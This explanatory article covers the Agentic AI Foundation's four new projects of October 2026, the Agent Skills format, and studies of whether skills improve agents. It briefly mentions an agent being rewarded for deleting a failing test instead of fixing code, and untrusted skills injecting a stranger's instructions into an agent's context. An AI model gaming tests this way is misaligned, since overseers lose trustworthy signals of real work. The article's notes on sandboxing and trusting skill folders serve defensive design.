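# The Agentic AI Foundation's Four New Projects of October 2026: Agent Skills, Open Responses, OpenEnv and OpenSandbox

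## What was announced on October 22, 2026, and the terms needed to follow it

The Agentic AI Foundation is part of the Linux Foundation and looks after open-source software and technical standards for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. On October 22, 2026, at the AGNTCon + MCPCon North America conference in San Jose, California, it announced four more projects. Anthropic contributed Agent Skills, OpenAI Open Responses, Hugging Face (a company best known for its AI model-sharing site) OpenEnv, and Alibaba OpenSandbox. In its press release, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted ten hosted projects, up from three when it launched in December 2025.

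The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) announced its three founding projects in December 2025. They were Anthropic's Model Context Protocol; goose, an agent program from the payments company Block; and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving guidance to coding agents. Three more joined before October 2026: the Agent2Agent protocol, which agents use to exchange messages and tasks; and agentgateway and Agent Router, which route traffic between agents, models and tools. OpenSandbox is the first project led by a Chinese company to enter the foundation, according to TMTPost's *阿里巴巴智能体沙箱进入AAIF体系，成中国首个被收录开源项目*.

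The four projects already existed before the announcement. *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) describes them as moving under the foundation's governance. PyTorchKR's *AAIF에 Agent Skills, Open Responses, OpenEnv, OpenSandbox 합류해 프로젝트 10개로* (2026) describes them the same way and adds that the foundation announced no change to how anyone uses them.

| Project | Given by | First public | Licence |
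|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Skills | Anthropic | October 2025 as a product feature, December 2025 as an open standard | Apache 2.0 (code), CC BY 4.0 (documents) |
| Open Responses | OpenAI | January 2026 | Apache 2.0 |
| OpenEnv | Hugging Face | October 2025 | BSD 3-Clause |
| OpenSandbox | Alibaba | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 |

Most of these dates appear in EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026). It also reports that Hugging Face had presented OpenEnv as a joint launch with Meta, so the table's "given by" slightly oversimplifies that project.

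All the licences already let anyone copy, alter and pass on the material before October 22, so the donations did not make the code more available. Anthropic handed over the name, the logo, the web domain and the GitHub organization, which is the account that holds the official files, according to its *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). Whoever controls those decides which version of the format is official. People from several companies will now maintain the Agent Skills standard, and Anthropic has proposed a formal procedure for extending it, according to Cornelißen's *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026). The foundation calls such an arrangement vendor-neutral governance, meaning that no company can decide a project's direction alone. Manik Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, argued for it in a keynote, saying "A protocol owned by one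 vendor is private property," as Vaughan-Nichols reported.

### From a language model to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. Suppose a shop's software has a function that should take 10% off a price. A programmer has written a test, a few lines of code that call the function with a price of 100 and check that the result is 90. The function returns 110, so the test fails. If the programmer pasted the function into a chat window, a model would very likely spot the plus sign that should be a minus. But the programmer would still have to find the right file, copy the code out, paste the correction in and run the test again. An agent does those steps too, and it can do so only because of fairly ordinary software around the model.

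That software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), the defined set of requests and replies through which one program uses another. The model usually runs on the machines of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the software sends requests to an address there, called the endpoint. Angie Jones, a vice president of the foundation, uses the same example of a failing test in *What Open Responses changes for AI developers*. She writes that the agent sends the user's request together with the tools it has available. A tool here is a function that the model may call for, such as one that reads a file, changes a file or runs the tests. The agent's request describes each tool in a sentence or two and lists the inputs it needs.

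The model can then reply with a tool call, a short structured message that names a function and gives its inputs, such as a request to run the tests in the pricing folder. The model only writes the request. A program called the harness reads it, runs the tests and sends the output back to the model in a new request. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses. The output shows that the function returned 110 where the test expected 90. The model's next tool call opens the file, another changes the sign, and a third runs the tests again. Once they pass, the model replies with ordinary text instead of a tool call, and the harness stops. An agent is a language model run in such a loop, choosing actions and seeing their results until the task ends.

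The harness can run somewhere other than the user's computer. According to the news aggregator daily.dev, OpenAI has added a ready-made loop to its API, a tool for typing commands, and a hosted workspace to run them in. A developer who uses these lets OpenAI handle part of the harness's work.

Every turn of the loop makes the next request longer. A model retains nothing between requests, so it needs the full history again each time: the user's sentence, the tool calls so far and their results. All of this must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. This text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fixing one wrong sign in a short function takes up little of the window, but in a large project with thousands of tests, a single run can print more text than the rest of the conversation combined. One remedy is compaction,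 which replaces the older part of the history with a shorter version. daily.dev lists it among OpenAI's additions. Agent Skills relies on another remedy, keeping material out of the window until the task requires it.

### Tools from outside, and training

So far the agent has used only tools that came with its harness. Perhaps a customer complained about the pricing error, and the details are in the company's bug tracker. Someone could write a separate connector for each pairing of harness and tracker, but the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol, makes most of that work unnecessary. The tracker's owner writes one small program, an MCP server, that offers the tracker's functions in a standard form, and any harness that supports the protocol can use them. In December 2025, a year after Anthropic introduced MCP, its *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic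 AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public servers. MCP covers the link between an agent and its tools, but not the link between the harness and the model, which Open Responses standardises.

A finished model has fixed weights, the numbers inside it that determine what it produces. Repairing the discount function leaves them unchanged, so the same model would start from the same place tomorrow. The weights change during training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a developer lets the model act, scores what it did with a number called the reward, and adjusts the weights to make high-reward behaviour more likely. For the failing test, the developer could prepare thousands of broken programs, let the agent attempt each one several times, and give a reward of 1 when the tests pass and 0 when they do not. The environment is the program that presents the broken code, receives the agent's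 actions and returns the results, often with a reward. It needs careful design because a careless scoring rule could reward an agent for deleting the failing test instead of fixing the code.

A team that wants its agent to get better at fixing tests can train the model, which takes many attempts, a lot of computing power and access to the weights. Or it can instead write better instructions and put them in the context window. Agent Skills takes the second approach. As Vaughan-Nichols notes, it supplies guidance for a task without changing the weights.

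### Specifications, software and hosted services

The differences between a specification, open-source software and a hosted service matter for what a foundation can own, though news reports tend to call all ten of the foundation's projects "tools". A specification is a written set of requirements that software must meet to be compatible. Open-source software is a program whose code anyone may run and change. A hosted service is a program that a company runs on its own machines for customers, usually for money.

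Open Responses shows how they differ. For years developers treated OpenAI's older API, Chat Completions, as a common format, although it had no written standard. On the day the foundation launched, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) wrote that the project he most wanted from it was a written specification of that API, "or a close equivalent", with a suite of compliance tests. He complained that dozens of slightly incompatible versions were in circulation. The first version of Open Responses came out about five weeks later, on January 15, 2026, according to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI가 AAIF에 기증한 Open Responses* (2026). It builds on OpenAI's newer Responses API and has compliance tests. To send a request, a developer needs an endpoint that follows the specification, and the examples PyTorchKR gives are commercial ones, Databricks Model Serving and Vercel AI Gateway. These services accept a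 request in the common format and translate it for models such as Claude and Gemini. The foundation hosts the specification, while the companies keep the services and their customers.

The other three projects differ in their mix of specification and software. Agent Skills is a format, so it is close to a pure specification, and many companies' harnesses read it. OpenSandbox includes a specification, called the sandbox protocol, and working software that implements it. OpenEnv is mainly software, a framework for building environments, but the foundation also describes it as a community hub for sharing them. Its deployment guide covers publishing to Hugging Face Spaces, a hosted service from the company that donated OpenEnv.

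### What each project is for

The foundation sorts the four projects into layers of a "stack", a set of software that works together. This grouping is easier to remember as four questions about the agent with the failing test.

A capable model can repair the discount function without help, but it has to be told that this team forbids changes to test files or wants a note in the change log after every repair. Jones writes in *Agent Skills* that an agent does not automatically know a team's process or what the team regards as a good result. A skill is a folder of instructions, with scripts and documents if needed, in which the team explains its process and standards once for any compatible agent.

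Software communicates with a model through its provider's API, and providers' APIs do much the same job in different formats. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Envoy AI Gateway becomes Agent Router and joins AAIF* (2026) describes how engineers at Bloomberg ran into this problem when they began connecting to several providers' models, and by 2024 were looking for a shared solution. With Open Responses, the harness can describe the request, the tools and the tool calls in one format and send them to any endpoint that follows the specification. Switching the discount repair from one company's model to another's should then require little more than a new address and model name.

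OpenEnv gives the environments where agents train a common interface, so a developer can connect the same set of broken programs to different training systems. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), written by the project's maintainers, describes the exchange. The training system starts an episode, which is one attempt at a task, and submits the agent's actions one by one. After each action, it receives what the agent may observe, a reward and a signal that shows whether the episode is over.

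When an agent runs a test, it executes code, and it may first download that code and install other people's packages. On an ordinary computer, these steps could reach files and services unrelated to the task. *The Sandbox as an Agent Primitive* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes this danger. A sandbox is an isolated place to run code so that it cannot freely affect the machine or network around it. OpenSandbox provides one set of commands to create a sandbox, work inside it and delete it afterwards. The same commands work with either of two common isolation systems, Docker and Kubernetes.

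Some early coverage conflated OpenEnv and OpenSandbox. In *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*, a report for the news site SiliconANGLE, Deutscher (2026) called sandboxes the focus of both projects and defined a sandbox as a simulation of the setting in which a model will later work. That definition is closer to a training environment. The two projects are easy to confuse because OpenEnv packages its environments in containers, which are also a common way to isolate software, and the foundation lists reinforcement learning among the uses of OpenSandbox. OpenSandbox can run the discount test and return the output, "expected 90, got 110", but it does not score that output. An OpenEnv environment contains the task and the rule that turns the output into a reward. A laboratory might well use both at once, with OpenSandbox to isolate the code and OpenEnv to run the episodes.

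Sources also disagree about when Agent Skills was released. Deutscher dates the release to December 2025, while David Soria Parra of Anthropic, in the foundation's October 2026 press release, spoke of launching it "a year ago" as an open standard. Each is partly right, because Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 as a feature of its own products and published the format as an open standard that December. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Skills* offers them for the Claude apps, Claude Code and the company's API. The longer technical account, Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), is dated October 16 and includes a note from December 18 announcing the open standard. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that step at the time as a change to something that already existed. Anthropic says that outside developers had already written software to load skills into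 rival products such as Codex and Cursor within weeks of the October launch.

Mammoth Times' *Anthropic Launches “Agent Skills” Open Standard* (2025) gives a third, incorrect date, saying that Anthropic donated the standard to the foundation in December 2025. Anthropic donated MCP that month, and Agent Skills followed ten months later.

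## Agent Skills: instructions an agent loads when it needs them

A skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md in it, and everything else in the format is optional. The file begins with a few labelled fields for the harness to process and continues with instructions for the model. The team with the failing discount test could write one like this:

```markdown
---
name: fix-failing-test
description: Diagnose and repair code when an automated test fails, following this team's rules. Use when a test run reports a failure or an unexpected value, even if the user only says that a price or total is wrong.
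compatibility: Requires Python and git
metadata:
  author: pricing-team
  version: "1.2"
allowed-tools: Read Bash(git:*)
---

# Repairing a failing test

1. Run the failing test alone. Note the expected and actual values.
2. Find the function it checks. Never edit the project's test files.
3. Make the smallest change that repairs the function.
4. Run scripts/run_related.py to repeat every test that uses it.
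5. Add a line to the project's change log, following
   the template in assets/change-note.md.

If the price involves tax or a currency conversion, read
references/rounding-rules.md before changing anything.
```

The part between the two rows of hyphens is the frontmatter, written in YAML, a plain-text notation for names and their values. The rest is the body, written in Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. Agent Skills' *Specification* defines six frontmatter fields and requires two.

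| Field | Required | Content and limits |
|---|---|---|
| name | Yes | 1 to 64 characters: lower-case letters, digits and single hyphens, with no hyphen at either end; the same as the folder's name |
| description | Yes | 1 to 1,024 characters on what the skill does and when to use it |
| license | No | The name of a licence, or of a licence file in the folder |
| compatibility | No | Up to 500 characters on what the skill needs, such as a product, a program or network access |
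| metadata | No | Any further names and values, such as an author or version |
| allowed-tools | No | Tools that the skill may use without asking first; experimental |

The allowed-tools line in the example would let the agent read files and run git, a program that records changes to code, without asking for confirmation each time. The body can take any form, but the specification recommends steps, examples and notes on unusual cases, in fewer than 500 lines.

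By custom, the `scripts` subfolder holds code for the agent to run, `references` holds documents for it to read, and `assets` holds templates, images and data files. An author can add any other files and folders.

The project also supplies a program, skills-ref, which checks the frontmatter against these rules. A skill that fails this check may still work in practice, because Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, a guide for companies that build agents, recommends loading a skill with a warning when its name is too long or differs from the folder's. The guide recommends leaving a skill out when the description is missing or the frontmatter is unreadable.

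### Loading in three stages

The format uses what its designers call progressive disclosure, so an agent with fifty such files doesn't have to put them all in the context window at the start.

When a session begins, the harness searches certain folders for SKILL.md files and copies each skill's name and description into a catalogue. It sends the catalogue to the model, either in the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's messages) or in the description of a special tool for opening skills. At this point the model has the two-sentence description of `fix-failing-test` but none of its five steps.

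Then the programmer reports that the discount test is failing. The skill's description matches this request, so the model calls its ordinary file-reading tool or the special one to load the full file. The harness returns the instructions, which puts the rule against editing test files in the context window. The programmer can also type a command such as `/fix-failing-test`, and the harness then inserts the instructions without the model having to request them.

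The agent uses the bundled files last, and only if the task needs them. A plain 10% discount involves no tax, so the agent doesn't read the rounding rules. It does run the script in step 4, but only the script's output has to enter the context window. When Anthropic introduced skills, it gave a similar example of a PDF skill that keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, which Claude opens only when it has a form to fill in. The skill also includes a Python script that lists a form's fields, and Claude can run it without loading the script or the PDF into context.

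The specification's guidelines are about 100 tokens for a skill's name and description and under 5,000 for its body. At startup, the names and descriptions of fifty skills therefore take about 5,000 tokens. Opening one skill adds up to 5,000 more, for a total of up to 10,000. Loading all fifty bodies at 5,000 tokens each would take 250,000, or 25 times as much. The gap grows over a task because the harness resends the whole history with every request. Over twenty requests, the model would process about 200,000 tokens of skill text with one skill open and 5 million with all fifty bodies loaded.

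These are recommendations, and a real library can use more tokens. English text averages very roughly four characters to a token, so a description of the full 1,024 characters would take about 250 tokens, and fifty of them about 12,500. Every installed skill adds to the catalogue, whether or not anyone uses it. TanStack's *Portable Agent Skills*, the documentation of a toolkit for software developers, describes a default cap of 4,000 tokens on the catalogue. Forty skills at 100 tokens each would reach that cap, and beyond it the software reports an error unless the developer has supplied a way to shorten the list. In an interview with Anthropic, the web-hosting company Vercel described an internal data-science agent that already has about 100 skills.

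An agent can also lose a skill's instructions during a long session. When the context window fills up, a harness may use compaction to replace older messages with a summary, and the instructions may be among those messages. The Agent Skills guide recommends exempting skill text from compaction, because the agent would otherwise carry on without the instructions and no error message would appear. In the pricing project, the first sign of the loss might be an edited test file.

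### How an agent chooses a skill

Most harnesses let the model choose a skill by comparing the user's request with the catalogue, rather than matching trigger words. The model has only each skill's name and description at this point, so good instructions in the body cannot make up for a bad description. If the description of `fix-failing-test` were "Helps with code", the model would be unlikely to open it when someone mentions a wrong price. With "Use for any programming task", the model would load the repair rules even when the user wants a new web page.

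Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions* gives "Process CSV files" as an example of a poor description (CSV is a simple file format for tables). The improved version lists the jobs the skill can do, such as summary statistics and charts, and says to use the skill when someone has a table to explore, even if they never mention CSV. The most important words should come early. The documentation for a set of skills from Qt, a maker of software development tools, warns that some platforms cut descriptions off after 250 characters, about a quarter of what the specification allows.

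A skill's author can measure whether its description makes the agent open the skill when it should. The Agent Skills guide suggests writing about twenty realistic requests, roughly half of which should cause the agent to open the skill. The most useful of the others are near misses, such as a request to load a CSV file into a database when the skill analyses CSV files. The same request can open a skill on one run and not on the next, so the author runs each at least three times and calculates how often the skill opened. A request that should open the skill passes if it does so in more than half of its runs. While rewriting the description, the author sets aside about 40% of the requests to check that the new wording also works on requests it was not written around.

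Anthropic's skill-creator skill automates this procedure. *Improving skill-creator* reports better triggering on five of the six public skills Anthropic tried. The test was small and run by the tool's maker, but it suggests that even Anthropic's descriptions could be improved.

An agent may not open a skill even if the skill has a good description. According to the same Agent Skills guide, agents typically consult skills only for work they cannot easily do alone, so they may not open one for a one-step request, even if it matches perfectly. The pricing team's bug, a plus sign that should be a minus, is easy to fix, so the agent might correct it without opening `fix-failing-test` and never add the line to the change log. Skills seem better suited to knowledge that the agent lacks than to rules that must hold every time. The team could put such a rule in AGENTS.md, the foundation's format for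 standing guidance to coding agents.

### Prompts, tools, MCP servers and fine-tuning

Once an agent opens a skill, the skill's body is text in the context window, as if the user had typed it. Unlike an ordinary prompt, a skill is stored under a name, with a description that lets the agent find it later. A colleague can correct the file, and everyone who installs the new version gets the correction. The Decoder's *OpenAI upgrades Responses API with features built specifically for long-running AI agents* places skills in a layer between system prompts and tools.

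Skills are harder to distinguish from tools when they contain a script. Anthropic describes bundled code as something Claude can execute "as tools", but in the stricter sense a tool is a function that the harness lists in its request to the model, with a name and a set of inputs. `run_related.py` is not on that list. The model learns about the script from step 4 of the instructions and runs it through a tool that the harness already provides, usually the command line. In a harness without such a tool, the model could read the script but not run it. Even when the script runs, the harness receives a general command instead of a call to a function it knows, so it has less information for deciding whether to ask the user for permission.

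Suppose the script also fetches the customer's complaint from the company's bug tracker. It would then do the job of an MCP server. The tracker's owner can maintain one MCP server for everybody, whereas the script is a copy in the team's folder. The script starts when the agent calls it, needs network access and a password wherever it runs, and stops working if the tracker changes and nobody updates it.

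Using both probably makes sense for most teams, with an MCP server to give the agent access to the tracker and a skill to explain how the team handles a complaint. Anthropic said at launch that it would explore this combination, and others have since started to package the two together. A Model Context Protocol working group, led by Ola Hungerford of Nordstrom and Peter Alexander of Anthropic, is studying how MCP servers could deliver skills. Agent Plugins, a separate standard, defines a package that can hold both skills and MCP servers.

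Unlike a skill, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, by training the finished model further on chosen examples. If the pricing team deletes the skill's folder, the skill stops having any effect from the next session. If the team switches to another company's model, it can keep using the folder, which it could not do with fine-tuned weights. However, a skill takes up part of the context window each time the agent loads it, and the model may overlook the skill or fail to follow it.

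### From a Claude feature to a shared format

Anthropic developed skills while working on Claude Code. By Anthropic's account, the agent handled general knowledge work well but often lacked the procedures that business tasks require. Within weeks of the October 2025 launch, developers had published thousands of skills on GitHub. The open standard followed on December 18.

Willison read the specification the next day and called it "deliciously tiny" but "quite heavily under-specified". His examples were the metadata field, which products can use for almost anything, and the allowed-tools field, which they do not have to support. The standard's homepage already listed Cursor, GitHub, VS Code and four other adopters. OpenAI was not listed, but within a day it added skills to the documentation for Codex, its coding agent.

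OpenAI went further in February 2026 by adding skills to its API. VentureBeat's *OpenAI upgrades its Responses API to support agent skills* reports that the company runs them on Linux machines it hosts and manages. A customer can move the skill folder elsewhere, but would have to replace the machine and OpenAI's management of it.

By October 2026, Anthropic counted more than 70 agent platforms that had integrated the format, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. It also reported 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Jones traces both figures to skills.sh, a public registry built by Vercel's chief of software, Andrew Qu. In February, Vercel's *skills night 69000 ways agents are getting smarter* put the totals at 69,000 skills and two million installations. In about eight months, the number of skills grew more than 14-fold and installations about 140-fold.

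Cornelißen cautions that outsiders cannot check the October numbers. The numbers are also a fairly loose measure of use, since an installation does not show that an agent ever opened the skill. Jones's examples from individual companies are better evidence that the format is portable. Engineers at Block share hundreds of skills for tasks such as reviewing code and responding to system failures, and use them with goose, Codex, Claude and Amp. At the marketing agency Brainlabs, employees in many roles submit skills through the note-taking program Notion, and a person reviews each one before the company distributes it.

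### Which files Anthropic donated

Either of two GitHub repositories could be taken for the donated project. `agentskills/agentskills` is the format's own repository. Its README lists the specification, documentation and a reference software kit, and directs readers elsewhere for example skills. `anthropics/skills` belongs to Anthropic. Mintlify, a documentation service, describes it as Anthropic's implementation for Claude, with example skills, templates and the skills Claude uses to create Word, PDF, PowerPoint and Excel files.

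The donation covers the format's repository, `agentskills/agentskills`, but Anthropic's announcement suggests that it doesn't include the company's own example skills. The Agentic AI Foundation's project page describes Agent Skills as an open format, and the announcement mentions only the GitHub organization that Anthropic had set up for the standard. The example skills are in a different organization, under Anthropic's name. Anthropic can still rewrite its PDF skill as it likes, but the project's maintainers decide whether to add a new field to SKILL.md.

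Those maintainers include engineers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, who serve as individuals. The two lead maintainers are David Soria Parra, who works at Anthropic, and Mahesh Murag, who co-wrote the company's 2025 article introducing skills.

Their decisions will also affect Agent Plugins, which Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel drew up without Anthropic and released in August 2026. Cornelißen explains that Agent Plugins has its own steering committee but refers to the Agent Skills specification for the skills inside its packages.

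### What each product decides for itself

The specification covers what goes inside a skill's folder but not where the folder goes. By convention, many products search a folder called `.agents/skills`, both in the current project and in the user's home folder, so that a skill installed for one agent is available to others. Some also search `.claude/skills`, because many people already keep skills there. If a skill in the project has the same name as one in the home folder, existing products give priority to the project's. An agent on a remote machine cannot read the user's home folder, so its maker has to provide another way to add skills, such as an upload page.

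Product makers also decide which skills to trust. A project downloaded from someone else may include skills, which could put a stranger's instructions into the agent's context. The Agent Skills guide suggests loading a project's skills only after the user has marked the folder as trusted, but the specification does not require it. TanStack lets developers require human approval before a skill loads, but this setting is off by default.

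Permissions also vary between products. The format covers them only in the allowed-tools field, which a product may ignore. Atlassian's *RFC-137-A*, a proposal for adding skills to apps built on the company's software, has the developer list permissions and tools in a separate file that Atlassian's platform reads, while SKILL.md holds the description and instructions. The script in the pricing team's folder might therefore run without approval in one product and require it in another. It might not run at all in a third, because the specification also lets each product choose which programming languages to support.

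The specification does not yet have a version number, so vendors cannot state which edition their products support. Anthropic has proposed numbered releases and security guidance for people who write and install skills, but Cornelißen notes that it gave no timetable for either. For now he recommends keeping to the two required fields and leaving out anything specific to one tool. To follow this advice, the pricing team would delete the allowed-tools line from its skill and approve each git command through its agent's permission system.

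## Whether skills help agents, and how they can harm users

The pricing team could test whether `fix-failing-test` is worth installing by giving an agent the same broken functions with and without the skill and counting the repairs. Several research groups made similar comparisons in 2026. Skills that people had chosen for the task usually produced large gains, while those from public collections mostly produced small gains or none, and some made agents worse.

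*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks in eight fields, and later studies have often reused these tasks. Most would take a human specialist more than an hour. Each task comes with skills that people wrote or selected and a program that checks the result. The researchers tried 18 pairings of a model with a harness on every task, aiming for three runs with the skills and three without. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with skills. All 18 pairings improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

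The gains were largest in natural science (28.8 points) and much smaller in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' training, which covers programming well and specialised laboratory procedures badly. Compact skills raised the pass rate by 19.0 points and exhaustive documentation by only 0.7, although the harder tasks may simply have come with longer skills.

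The average probably overstates what a typical user would gain, because reviewers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The skills may also fit the tasks too closely. Li and colleagues barred skills that contained a task's answer and checked for leaks automatically. But *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites a task that asks an agent to find days of flooding at river stations. Its three skills supply the data service to call, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days, which together come close to a solution.

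*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reran the same 87 tasks with three models in three harnesses. All nine combinations scored higher with skills, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. GPT-5.5 in Codex gained 11.9 points, compared with 19.7 in the original study, even though Cheng and colleagues told the agents to use the skills.

### When a skill makes the result worse

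In SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks had lower average pass rates with skills. The losses were at most 7.4 points, but an average over 18 pairings can hide larger ones. Cheng and colleagues found 32 tasks where the same skills helped some pairings and hurt others. With only three runs per condition, some of these reversals must be due to chance.

An exam-scheduling task shows how skills can make an agent do worse. The task allows any method, but its skills favour integer programming, an exact mathematical technique that is easy to set up wrongly. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. In one failed run, it made an error in the formulation, corrected it and spent the remaining time debugging. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills. In one of them, its solver stopped and the model switched to a simpler method.

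*Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such differences can arise because a strong model fills in steps that a skill leaves out, while a weak model follows the text and omits them. Rewriting a skill for a particular weak model raised that model's pass rate, which fits this explanation. However, weaker models sometimes gain more. In Li and colleagues' results, MiniMax M3 gained 23.3 points, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 gained 8.4 in the same harness.

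### Ordinary public skills

*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from skills instead of tasks. It matched each of 98 public software engineering skills with a real GitHub project and used a language model to write ten requirements to exercise each skill. Four pairings of a harness and a model attempted every requirement once with the skill and once without. Over 3,920 comparisons, the average share of checks passed was 76.6% without the skill and 76.9% with it.

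Only six skills had a statistically significant effect, four of them helpful and two harmful. The researchers tested each skill at the 5% level, so chance alone could produce about five such results among 98 skills. Two of the effects are still too large and consistent to dismiss. A skill for Viper, a standard library for handling program settings, raised the score by 17.7 points and helped in all four pairings. Without the skill, the agents wrote their own replacement for the library in half of the runs. A skill on asyncio, Python's system for running tasks concurrently, lowered the score by 17.0 points and was harmful in all four pairings.

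Another skill gave relevant advice that led the agent to go against the user's instructions. The task was to add four workflow files to a folder called `ci/`. Without the skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 did this correctly and passed all 16 checks. With it, the model copied a template that named a different folder, put the files there and failed 14 checks. Han and colleagues therefore advise against templates with fixed paths and values. The pricing team's skill has one such path, to the template for change-log notes, but the risk is small because that file is inside the skill's own folder.

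The contrast with SkillsBench may partly reflect differences between the studies. Han and colleagues tested only software engineering, where SkillsBench also found smaller gains, and they kept skills that made no difference. Their agents also already passed three quarters of the checks unaided.

### Skills that models write

An agent that could write its own skills would save people time. Li and colleagues tried this with three pairings of a model and a harness. The agent wrote skills for a task with Anthropic's skill-creator, then attempted the task with only those skills. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while the human-selected skills raised them by 18.2 to 24.8 points for the same pairings. The agent never opened some of the new skills, and others presented errors as certain. Writing the skills also took effort away from the task.

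Those agents wrote the skills before they had tried the task. Other systems let a model learn from earlier attempts and test a skill before keeping it, with much better results. In *SkillCommit* (2026), skills written by two larger models raised the accuracy of a small one, Qwen3.5-9B, by averages of 26.3 and 20.8 points across four tasks. *WikiSkill* (2026) also reports that skills refined through one model's experience often help another. But a very small model's skills included workarounds for its limitations, such as keeping Python commands to one line, and these held back the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash.

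In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) ran three agents on 486 office tasks, which were either questions about long financial documents or spreadsheet edits. A model studied where the agents had failed, and three skill-writing tools, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and the researchers, turned its notes into skills. The agents then repeated the tasks with each set of skills. Across all the comparisons, there were 553 cases where an agent solved a task it had previously failed and 324 where it failed a task it had previously solved.

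Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so part of both totals is random variation. Three of the 18 comparisons remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. All three involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spreadsheets, where the pass rate rose from 70.2% to between 81.1% and 82.1%. This gain is substantial, but the skills came from failures on the same tasks that the agent then repeated.

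Tank and Nama also traced the cause of 81 losses on the financial questions. In 59, an agent followed a skill's procedure to the wrong table, date or definition, though it had read the right one when working without the skill. In 14, the agent had not opened any skill, but the descriptions in its catalogue appear to have changed what it did. An unused skill can therefore worsen an agent's answers as well as use tokens for its description.

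### Picking from a large library

In most of these tests, someone had already found the right skill for the agent. Liu and colleagues removed that help step by step on 84 SkillsBench tasks, using a collection of 34,198 public skills. The table gives pass rates, as a percentage of runs, for two of the models they tested.

| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
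| None | 35.4 | 20.5 |
| The task's own skills, with an order to load them all | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| The task's own skills, with a free choice | 51.2 | 31.6 |
| The task's own skills among distracting ones | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| Whatever it found in the full collection, including the task's own skills | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Whatever it found in the collection without the task's own skills | 38.4 | 19.7 |

Claude's gain from using skills shrank from 20 points to 3. Qwen and a third model, Kimi K2.5, scored slightly lower than they did without skills, with Kimi falling from 21.8% to 19.8%. These drops equal about two runs out of 252 for Qwen and five for Kimi, so they are better evidence that the skills didn't help than that they did harm.

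Claude opened all of a task's own skills in 49% of runs when it could freely choose which to open, and in 31% when there were distracting skills. Li and colleagues concluded that finding skills is usually not the main obstacle, but they counted an agent as having found the skills if it opened any of the task's skills, and they did not add distracting ones.

A search can also return a skill that covers the right subject but doesn't do what the task requires. Cheng and colleagues describe a task in which laboratory results are in mixed, unlabelled units. The top-ranked skill converts medical units but requires the original unit as input, and identifying that unit is the hard part. The second-ranked skill includes the normal range for each measurement, which lets the agent work out the unit. Ranking skills by the operations they support, instead of by subject, raised pass rates by 4.35 to 5.80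 percentage points, or only three or four more passes in the 69 runs per condition.

The three-stage loading that saves tokens may make the right skill harder to find, because the agent chooses from names and descriptions alone. *Skill2Query* (2026) cites an experiment with about 80,000 skills in which this design severely impaired retrieval when many skills had similar purposes. *SkillCenter* (2026) compared skills from a keyword search with a placebo of three irrelevant skills of similar length. The skills from the search never did better than the placebo. The one skill a task needed made a decisive difference, but only when it contained something the agent did not know.

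An agent can recover some of the loss by rewriting the skills it retrieves. Liu and colleagues had Claude try the task, judge which retrieved skills had helped and rewrite them before starting again. This raised its pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection contained the right skills, but did not help when it lacked them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a general test of command-line work that was not designed around skills, Claude scored 57.7% without skills, 61.4% with retrieved skills and 65.5% with rewritten ones.

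All these results come from models that newer ones have since surpassed. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to test current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, with no skills, with hand-picked skills, and with a library of skills to choose from. They have published the design and four scientific tasks, but not yet the results.

### Whether standard packaging reduces hallucination

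In reporting the donation, Deutscher wrote that consistent organization makes data easier for agents to process, "which lowers the risk of hallucinations" (false or invented details that a model presents as fact). The article gives no evidence for this claim. A proper test would give agents the same instructions in the standard format and in an irregular one, then count the invented details in their work.

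Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) came closest to that test in *SkillJuror*. They rewrote the skills for 82 SkillsBench tasks in two layouts with the same content. One put all the instructions in a single file, and the other had a short SKILL.md that pointed to supporting files. Agents passed 17 more of 410 trials with the second layout, a gain of 4.1 percentage points. They also consulted 3.85 parts of the skill per run instead of 1.18, though the single-file version had fewer parts to open. The experiment gives modest support to splitting a skill into several files, but it does not test Deutscher's claim, because both layouts are valid Agent Skills and the researchers counted passes rather than invented details.

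A skill can correct an error by supplying the right fact. In *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026), agents kept using an outdated name for Hugging Face's command-line program until a skill gave them the new one. Putting the new name in an ordinary prompt would probably have worked as well.

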